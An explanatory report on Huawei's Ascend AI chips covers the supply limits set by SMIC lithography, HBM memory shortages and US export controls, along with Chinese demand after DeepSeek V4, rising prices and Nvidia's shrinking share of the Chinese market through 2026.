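# Huawei's decision to limit foreign sales of Ascend AI chips, September 2026

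## Ascend chips and the parts that limit their supply

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company could not meet demand in China for its Ascend chips, which it designs for training and running AI models, and so had no plan to expand broadly abroad. A few countries would still receive very small quantities, according to the press transcript in *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达*, from 界面新闻 (Jiemian News). Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment for training advanced models, as Reuters reported in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026), so a shortage of Ascend chips limits how much computing power Chinese AI developers can buy. It also leaves few chips for foreign customers who want an alternative to Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for AI chips.

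Xu attributed the shortage to supply and asked Huawei's parts suppliers to expand faster. Huawei designs its chips but depends on other firms for most of the silicon and memory inside them. Between 2019 and 2024, the US government cut Huawei off from the best foreign makers of those parts, and Chinese suppliers have had to replace them one by one.

### What an AI chip contains

In the industry, "chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a finished package containing several dies. A packaged AI chip needs two main kinds of part. Logic dies do the computing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and moves it in and out of the logic dies very fast.

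HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked vertically, which gives a lot of capacity in a small area. Each stack sits right beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of tiny wires. These wires are too fine and dense for a circuit board, so manufacturers mount the logic dies and the memory on an interposer, usually a flat piece of silicon that holds the copper wiring and does no computing. Epoch AI, a research group that published an analysis of Huawei's chips in 2026, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 square millimetres. Designers who want more computing power than one die can provide have to place several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

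The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 and still on sale in 2026, has a similar layout, with two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes of memory. If the memory comes in stacks of 16 gigabytes, each chip needs eight. A surplus of one part can't make up for a shortage of the other. If Huawei has enough logic dies for 100 packages but enough memory for only 60, it can finish at most 60, and some of those will fail in assembly, wasting the good parts in them.

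### What training, prefill and decode demand

How much slow memory reduces a chip's performance depends on the work the chip does. In training, chips run a model on batches of examples, calculate how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) contributed to the errors, and adjust the parameters. This takes a lot of arithmetic and memory. The largest training runs also spread the work over tens of thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so part of each chip's computing capacity sits idle until data arrives.

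Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available at once, so the chip can fetch a parameter from memory and apply it to every token (a word or part of a word) before fetching the next parameter. The chip does a lot of computing for each byte it moves, so fast logic matters more than fast memory.

Decode is the stage in which the model produces its answer. It writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters again, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far. The chip does little arithmetic for each byte it reads, so memory speed largely determines how fast the model answers.

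Huawei built two versions of its 2026 chip with the same computing silicon, one for prefill and one for decode and training. The prefill version, the Ascend 950PR, has 128 gigabytes of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. The other, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 gigabytes of faster but scarcer memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second.

To estimate roughly how much memory speed matters, suppose that a model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on either chip, and that the chip must read all of them for each token. The 950DT can read them 40 times a second, so it can generate at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, while the 950PR can generate at most 16. During prefill the two should run at about the same speed. Real services process many users' requests together, so one reading of the parameters serves them all and total output is far higher. But the chip still has to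 read each user's KV cache separately, so the 950DT's faster memory remains an advantage.

### How US controls cut off Huawei's suppliers

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. The US government accused Huawei of having ties to China's military, which the company denies (Gordon 2024, *Huawei shrugs off U.S. sanctions to take top place*).

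TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, could still produce Huawei's best processors in Taiwan after the listing, because the 2019 restrictions covered foreign-made goods only when American content made up a large enough share of their value. In 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap by extending the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Every advanced factory needed both. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped shipping to it in September, though some TSMC-made chips later reached Huawei through an intermediary.

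That left SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which could not buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China. In October 2022 the United States added broad limits on exports of American chipmaking tools. *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) names Applied Materials and Lam Research among the suppliers that can no longer sell their most sophisticated equipment to China.

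The October 2022 rules also stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia had held about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the restrictions, according to *Competition Heats Up in AI Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its customers began looking for a substitute. In August 2023 the search company Baidu ordered 1,600 Ascend 910Bs, the predecessor of the 910C. The order was very small for a data centre, but Baidu expected tighter rules, which took effect that October. American policy was therefore creating customers for Ascend while making the chips harder to manufacture.

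### Seven-nanometre chips on older machines

SMIC can still make 7-nanometre-class chips because EUV is not strictly necessary for them. "7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation and no longer the measurement of any one feature. The finest wires in such a chip lie roughly 40 nanometres apart, counting from the centre of one to the centre of the next. SMIC's machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a regular pattern is given by a standard formula:

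*line width = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and is 1.35 in the best DUV machines. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The narrowest possible line is therefore about 36 nanometres wide. The gap next to each line has to be just as wide, so the centres of neighbouring lines must be at least about 72 nanometres apart, nearly double the spacing the chip needs.

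Engineers can get around this by printing the pattern in stages. They expose some of the lines, process the wafer, and then add more lines in the gaps. Two to four rounds can achieve the spacing of a 7-nanometre chip. TSMC used this method with DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. SMIC followed, and in 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor.

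The first drawback of repeated exposures is that a factory finishes fewer wafers with the same machines. A layer that needs four exposures occupies a lithography machine for about four times as long as a layer that needs one, and each exposure adds other processing steps.

Using multiple exposures also lowers yield, the share of dies that work, because each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones and every extra step can introduce a defect. Ying-Wu Liu, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, told Gao and Wu that the technique uses more resources than EUV and is prone to alignment errors and lower yields. One of their unnamed sources described SMIC's 7-nanometre lines in late 2024 as unreliable and low in yield. Another said that engineers on at least one trial line had replaced Chinese equipment with foreign machines to keep output at a reasonable level. Neither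 Huawei nor SMIC commented on these anonymous accounts, but the difficulties they describe are the ones an engineer would expect from multiple exposures.

Defects affect AI chips more than phone chips because a bigger die is more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei reduced the logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, which was to rely much more on SMIC. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade.

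### Phones or AI chips in early 2024

By early 2024, SMIC's capacity was already so tight that Huawei could get more Ascend 910B chips only by getting fewer Kirin processors for its Mate 60 phones. In February, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that strong demand for Ascend chips had led Huawei to slow phone production. According to Gordon's account of the report, a single facility was making both products and struggling with low yields. Huawei did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

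The phones Huawei held back were a major product. In the first two weeks of that year, Huawei had been China's best-selling smartphone brand for the first time since the 2019 blacklisting. Each Ascend also displaced many phone chips. The Kirin 9020, a later phone chip, measures 137 square millimetres, so the two logic dies of one 910C take up about as much of a wafer as ten phone processors, before allowing for defective dies. A person familiar with Huawei's business told Gao and Wu in November 2024 that the company needed tens of millions of Kirin chips a year and aimed to make hundreds of thousands of Ascends.

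All accounts of the slowdown go back to the one Reuters report, so the scale of the slowdown is uncertain. The competition for capacity is better established because Huawei has since acknowledged it. On 29 September 2026, a reporter asked Huawei executive Richard Yu how the company divided its supply between phones and AI. According to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), Yu answered that China's advanced chipmaking capacity, which Ascend also used, still fell short of fast-growing demand, but that Huawei could broadly meet its current phone shipments. Yu also said that China still relied on DUV machines and was developing its own EUV equipment.

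### The memory controls of December 2024

Until the end of 2024, Huawei could get memory more easily than logic chips, because Chinese buyers could still order from the three companies that make nearly all of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began requiring a licence to sell HBM to China. Like the rule applied to TSMC's chips four years earlier, this one covered foreign products that depended on American technology, so it applied to the Korean firms too. Chinese companies had bought heavily in the months before, which delayed the effect.

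China had no ready replacement. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, could produce ordinary memory in quantity, but stacking memory dies into HBM is itself a complex process, and CXMT was only beginning to expand it. Epoch AI judges that even at the start of 2026, CXMT made too little HBM to support hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. By then CXMT was making meaningful amounts of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory.

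This probably explains the slower memory in the 950PR, though Huawei has not said so. When the company announced the Ascend 950 in September 2025, TechCentral.ie reported that it would use high-bandwidth memory (*Huawei wants to challenge Nvidia with new Ascend AI chips*, 2025). Epoch AI infers that the PR version has something closer to LPDDR. Its memory has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's, and Huawei was already mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when Chinese HBM was extremely scarce. A picture that purports to show the 950PR also shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The picture is weak evidence, and Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed a special memory for Huawei that fits neither category. Either way, Huawei could sell AI chips for prefill without using the HBM it needed for the 950DT.

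## 2025: stockpiled parts and a public roadmap

Huawei raised Ascend output in 2025 largely by using up foreign parts it had obtained before American controls and enforcement cut off the supply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, while 653,000 of the 2025 chips were to be 910Cs. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because a 910C has two logic dies and a 910B has only one.

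### Logic dies from TSMC

After the 2020 ban, Huawei obtained TSMC-made dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, which bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers, according to an April 2025 report from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 2.9 million Ascend dies reached Huawei in total.

That would cover nearly everything Huawei shipped in those two years. If all the 2025 chips other than 910Cs were 910Bs, the two years' output contained 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, not counting those lost in assembly. Patel and colleagues include some SMIC dies in their totals. In September 2025, they expected the TSMC stock to run out within nine months.

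Teardowns also provide physical evidence of the TSMC dies. TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that takes chips apart to see who made the components, announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. In October it said that several samples contained TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that it had halted production and sales of the chips involved since TechInsights analysed the same die in October 2024. A few samples aren't enough to establish what share of 910Cs used TSMC silicon, but old dies in a chip on sale in 2025 are what you would expect if Huawei was drawing on a stockpile.

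### Memory from South Korea

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, of which Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million. About 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived between 2 December 2024, when the US announced its memory controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

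Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks but assumes that Huawei received only 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of all packages fail in assembly. Its headline figure is a stockpile of more than 10 million stacks, enough for about 1 million Ascend 910Cs or 2 million 910Bs, which need half as much memory. On the same assumptions, it estimates that Huawei used 7.6 million stacks in late 2024 and 2025 to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 working 910Cs in 2026.

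Huawei may have kept receiving some memory after the ban. SemiAnalysis alleged that the distributor CoAsia Electronics shipped Samsung HBM to Faraday Technology, a design firm, which had it packaged with cheap logic dies so that the product technically complied with the rules (relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*). Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after SemiAnalysis exposed it. Epoch AI used unusual jumps in the two companies' revenue, and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, to estimate how much memory was smuggled. It calculates that smuggling in 2025 saved Huawei enough of its stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

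Epoch AI's figure for 2025 output is 800,000 units, close to that of Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to be nearly gone by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's estimate has it lasting into 2026. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei had enough logic dies for 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 but too little HBM to finish them. Both estimates start from 13 million stacks, so an error in that number would affect both.

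### How well the 2025 estimates hold up

Patel and colleagues rejected the much lower figure of 200,000 Ascends that had appeared in reports about Huawei's production. Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech in Shanghai on 18 September, that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its Atlas 900 systems since their launch in March. Each holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, so full systems would account for over 115,000 chips in about six months, not counting any sold in other forms. That makes 200,000 for the whole year look low, though it doesn't confirm 805,000.

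Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, said in August 2025 that the company's cloud division had more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, according to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. This number is harder to use because the cards could have accumulated over several years. Their combined computing power was 75.8 exaflops, or about 320 teraflops each (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). A 910C in a full Atlas 900 delivers about 780 teraflops. If Huawei measured both in the same way, most of the Guizhou cards were older models.

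### The roadmap of 18 September 2025

Huawei had said little about its chip plans since the 2019 sanctions. Then, a day before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Xu gave dates for four Ascend chips in his speech. He promised a new generation each year, with double the computing power of the last. The table combines Xu's dates with the specifications listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Computing power is in petaflops (thousands of teraflops) for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI.

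| Chip | Planned release | Computing power (petaflops) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 1 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 4 | 288 | 14.4 |

For comparison, Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, delivers about 2 petaflops in this format.

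Xu also announced that Huawei had its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, and presented HiBL as the low-cost option. Huawei still depended on Chinese memory makers such as CXMT to manufacture these memories. Ten days earlier, Patel and colleagues had argued that slower memory such as LPDDR would not solve the HBM shortage, because it was unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei offered the 950PR for narrower tasks, namely prefill and the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

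The later chips also need more from Huawei's suppliers. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's logic dies with the same process as the 950's, so the doubling can't come from denser circuits. Huawei would have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package. Either way, each chip would take up more of a wafer, and yields would probably fall.

Huawei met the roadmap's first date, for the 950PR. In September 2026 it brought the 960 generation forward to the first and third quarters of 2027.

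### Linking many weaker chips

Xu said that mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, and that Huawei was responding by building larger systems. These systems, which Huawei calls SuperPoDs, link hundreds or thousands of Ascends through a fast internal network so that the chips can work on one model together. The Atlas 900, also known as the CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Xu announced the Atlas 950, with 8,192 950DTs, for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, for a year later.

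The main engineering problem is connecting cabinets over long distances. Xu said that copper cables carry enough data but can join two cabinets at most, while ordinary optical links reach further but fail too often. Huawei's solution was an optical network that automatically switches around faults, which Xu said worked over more than 200 metres.

All 384 chips in the Atlas 900 can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't achieve this with 8,192 chips, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but distant ones communicate over shared links that can become congested. The system works well if software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips.

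One suitable job is running a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading these networks over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks such systems could narrow Nvidia's lead in practice, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to say by how much.

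Xu said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for late 2026. But the NVL144 is one rack with 72 packaged chips, while the Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets. By Xu's figures, one Nvidia package does as much computing as about 17 Ascends.

The CloudMatrix 384 also needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent for the same amount of computing, according to TrendForce. Wang Shen of the research firm Omdia told Reuters that Huawei was using its strength in networking and China's advantages in power supply to offset weak chip manufacturing.

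Networking and electricity can't make up for a chip shortage, though, because the strategy requires more chips. If Huawei made as many 950DTs in a year as SemiAnalysis projected for all Ascend chips in 2025, they would fill fewer than 100 Atlas 950s.

### Forecasts of more capacity

Many observers in autumn 2025 expected manufacturing to keep up. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, took Huawei's openness as a sign that advanced chipmaking capacity was "no longer such a big constraint" on marketing its chips, as Goh and Pan reported in *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans*.

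Three weeks earlier, the Financial Times had reported plans for a large expansion of China's AI chip production, citing people familiar with the plans. A factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was to start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, according to Reuters' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reduce Nvidia's dependency* (2025). Together, the three could exceed the existing capacity of SMIC's similar production lines. It was unclear who would own them, and Huawei denied planning its own plants. SMIC also intended to double its 7-nanometre output in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025), which cited the same Financial Times report.

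Patel and colleagues were also optimistic about logic dies. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that at most 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. But they expected HBM to limit Huawei's output, so Zhang's remark could be right about factories and still be wrong about how many chips Huawei could finish.

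Later reporting cast doubt on the wafer estimate. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers a month, citing two unnamed people. The target was 100,000 within one to two years. Actual output can be well below installed capacity, and the two estimates may define "advanced" differently, but the gap is large. If Nikkei Asia's figure is right, 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend would have used all of China's advanced output, leaving nothing for Huawei's phones or other chip designers.

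Huawei's internal forecasts could also overstate new manufacturing. Its projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in stock, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by IEEE ComSoc.

### What had happened by late 2026

There is no public sign that the Huawei-dedicated factories had reached volume production. Nikkei Asia found in February 2026 that PengXinWei, a chipmaker linked to Huawei, was a base for research and pilot lines, and that making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres was still only a goal at another, Dongguan Guangmao. In August, James (2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class contract chipmaker in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

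A doubling of SMIC's wafer capacity is harder to check because the company does not publicly describe any of its facilities as advanced. In May 2026, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* still treated it as a possibility. By July, 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre-class capacity, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026).

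SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter and raised prices, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third. But those figures cover the whole company, including its older processes. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, attributed the third-quarter growth partly to AI-related power, memory and controller chips. Output of 7-nanometre chips may have grown a good deal without doubling, though according to Richard Yu it had not caught up with demand.

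A second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong group's Huali, was testing production of 7-nanometre chips in 2026 with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. It planned a capacity of only a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year, according to *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips*.

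## January to August 2026: Chinese orders exceed supply

Before 2026, Huawei struggled to sell Ascend chips to China's big private internet companies. The government was encouraging them to use domestic chips, but industry sources told Reuters that the companies would not buy the 910C in large quantities. By the end of April 2026, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent were all asking Huawei for the newer 950PR, which had just entered mass production.

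### What customers liked about the 950PR

Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR in January. Reuters' *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (27 March 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that the tests had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the chip. The 950PR has only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C, but it responds faster and is more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

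Most Chinese developers had written their code for CUDA. To use a 910C, they had to move it to CANN, Huawei's system, and fix whatever no longer worked. The 950PR made the move easier, but developers still considered CANN well behind CUDA in usability and maturity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

Huawei had also designed the chip for inference, the kind of computing for which Chinese demand was growing fastest. Technology companies were moving from developing models to running them for customers, and an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw had become very popular. An agent completes a task in many steps and runs the model at each one, so a single request can take far more computing than a chatbot's reply.

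### How DeepSeek's V4 brought orders forward

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, released V4, a model it had tuned for Ascend chips, in late April. V4 is free to download, use and modify, so any cloud company can run it on its own machines and charge for access. Alibaba Cloud offered it on the day of release at DeepSeek's own prices, and Tencent Cloud launched a preview service the same day. Each company then needed enough chips to handle its customers' requests, because those customers could switch to a competitor selling the same model.

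DeepSeek published V4 in standard formats that also work with CUDA, so the model did not have to run on Ascends. But it had given Huawei, and not Nvidia or AMD, early access to optimise the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A cloud company that bought Ascends could therefore offer a leading model without doing most of the adaptation work itself.

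The 950PR also had a technical advantage over other Chinese chips. Reuters described it as the only one that could calculate in a more compressed number format, which Tom's Hardware identifies as FP8. An FP8 number takes up one byte, while the 16-bit formats common in AI take two. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.6 terabytes in FP8 and fit in the memory of 13 950PRs, compared with 25 in a 16-bit format. FP8 also reduces the data the chip has to move for every token, which is especially useful because the 950PR's memory is slow.

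Earlier in April, before V4's release, the technology news site The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had together ordered hundreds of thousands of the new chips to prepare for the model, which they wanted to sell through their cloud services and build into their own applications. On 29 April, after the release, Reuters reported that the same three companies were approaching Huawei about new orders, and that other cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips were also trying to buy. Interest in the chips had begun with the tests in January, and V4 made it more urgent.

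All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, five for The Information and three for Reuters. Neither outlet gives a figure for any single company, and Huawei, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to Reuters. Approaches about orders also may not have led to purchases. The best public confirmation of the shortage comes from DeepSeek, which said the price of the larger V4 model could fall significantly in the second half of the year, once Huawei was shipping Ascend 950 systems "at scale". DeepSeek expected the constraints to continue until then.

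Few of the chips customers ordered that spring arrived quickly. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, most in the second half. In mid-September, Xu said the quantity on the market was still small, 虎嗅网 reported.

### Rising prices

The Information's five sources said that the orders for V4 had raised the price of the 950PR by 20 percent in a few weeks. Reuters reported on September 10 that the price of a 950PR card had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 (about $12,000), and that of a 910C from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the unreleased 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier.

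How much the 950PR's price rose depends on the starting price. In March, Reuters' sources expected the card to cost about 50,000 yuan. The 20 percent increase reported in April would bring that to 60,000 yuan, which Reuters later gave as the price at the start of the year but which may have been the spring price. If so, the card had become at least 60 percent more expensive than Huawei first planned.

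Strong demand was part of the reason, but the sources for the September report mainly blamed the cost of HBM. They said Chinese chipmakers had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the American controls of December 2024, typically paying several times as much as buyers elsewhere. Memory was also getting more expensive outside China. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected. Still, Huawei could pass on higher costs only because customers were willing to pay them.

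The 910C remained more expensive than the newer 950PR, possibly because its memory is twice as fast. On 28 August, Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that none were left to buy. This is a single report, but it is consistent with the price rise. The chip could have sold out without enormous demand, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei started the year with enough foreign memory for only about 280,000 more 910Cs.

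### Huawei's $12 billion forecast

Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, published around 1 May. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the forecast was based on orders Huawei had already received, mostly for the 950PR. Arámburo, summarising the story for Reuters, wrote that the agency could not immediately verify it.

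The $12 billion figure is plausible. If Huawei sold all 750,000 of the 950PRs it planned to ship at 60,000 yuan each, it would take in 45 billion yuan, or about $6.7 billion. That is a little over half of $12 billion, which is consistent with the statement that most orders were for this chip. The full $12 billion would be more than half of the $21 billion that Morgan Stanley expected all Chinese AI chip suppliers to earn in 2026.

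The forecast dates from May, so it leaves out most of the price increases, which could push revenue above $12 billion. Revenue could fall short if Huawei failed to deliver the chips on time. The forecast understates demand if Huawei was turning orders away or postponing them to 2027.

### How both governments kept Nvidia out

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell in China under American rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use. The government granted some licences in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from sales under them. The Chinese government also blocked imports of the H20 that year.

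The Trump administration then agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China, and in February 2026 it licensed small amounts for particular customers. Chinese authorities had given their approval by late March. But no H200s had arrived by the end of April, because the two governments had set conflicting conditions. American regulators required customers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Tom's Hardware.

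The sales were also unattractive for Nvidia. The American licences required each H200 to be inspected in the United States before it went to China, so Nvidia had to import it and pay a 25 percent tariff. In its report for the quarter ended 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said it had not been able to pass any of this cost on to customers. It had shipped only a fraction of the H200s it had licences for, which it blamed on restrictions by the Chinese government.

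A few Nvidia H200s did reach Chinese companies. In late August, an article on the investment platform Webull relayed reports that ByteDance and Tencent had begun to receive them. Chinese regulators were approving each purchase separately and wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. The article is a weak source, but its account agrees with Nvidia's.

By the summer, the Chinese government was blocking many of the H200 sales that the US government would have allowed. Even if China had lifted its restrictions, Nvidia's sales there would not have returned to their old scale, because the US licences covered only small quantities and the US still banned Nvidia's best chips.

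### How much of the Chinese market Nvidia still had

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025 and 2026 range from zero to 40 percent, partly because they cover different periods and products. Most come from two research firms, Bernstein and TrendForce. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives Bernstein's figures for AI chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) gives TrendForce's figures for AI servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given rougher estimates.

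| Period | Share of the Chinese market | Who made the estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before US controls | Nvidia about 95% | Huang | ABC News |
| 2024 | Nvidia 66% | Bernstein | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | Nvidia about 40%, Huawei about the same | Bernstein | ABC News |
| 2025 | All foreign suppliers 34% | TrendForce | Deng |
| Spring 2026 | Nvidia zero | Huang | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 (forecast) | Nvidia about 8%, Huawei about 50% | Bernstein | ABC News |
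| 2026 (forecast) | All foreign suppliers 21% | TrendForce | Deng |

Huang's "zero" was roughly right for new data-centre chips when he said it, because the H200s had not yet shipped. In the quarter to July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. Reuters puts China's AI chip market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter if sales are even, so Nvidia's share of that market was at most about 7 percent and possibly much lower. Bernstein's 8 percent does not contradict the company's accounts, but it looks high for the full year, because Nvidia sold no H200s in China in the first months and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecasts.

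TrendForce and Bernstein must have counted different things for 2025, because Bernstein's share for Nvidia alone is larger than TrendForce's share for all foreign suppliers. One likely reason is that Bernstein left out the chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, which TrendForce lists separately at 20 percent of the market. Without them, TrendForce's foreign share rises from 34 to about 43 percent, close to Bernstein's figure for Nvidia. The same adjustment doesn't reconcile the forecasts for 2026. It raises TrendForce's foreign share to 27 percent, which would fit Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia only if AMD and other foreign companies together sold more than twice as much as Nvidia.

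Nvidia also reported that revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong nearly doubled in a year, to $7.9 billion in the quarter to July. This is a poor measure of its sales to data centres in China, because it covers all of Nvidia's products, including graphics cards for games, and counts sales by where the direct customer has its head office. The chips may then go to another country or company.

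### Did buyers want Ascends or just any chips?

The best evidence that customers wanted the 950PR on its merits is the contrast with the 910C. The big internet companies were reluctant to buy the 910C even though the government was already promoting domestic chips, but they became much more interested after testing the 950PR. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia chips had also become harder to get in the meantime. Still, the people who spoke to Reuters gave specific reasons for liking the 950PR that concerned the chip itself.

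This preference was for a chip to run models, and the relevant competitor was the H20. Reuters reported that the 950PR significantly outperforms the H20 but falls short of the H200. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but warns that nobody can verify this because the H20 does not directly support the 4-bit format used in the comparison. There is no good evidence that Chinese companies would have chosen an Ascend over an H200 if both had been freely available. The H200's weak sales do not show which chip they would have chosen, because the Chinese government was restricting those sales.

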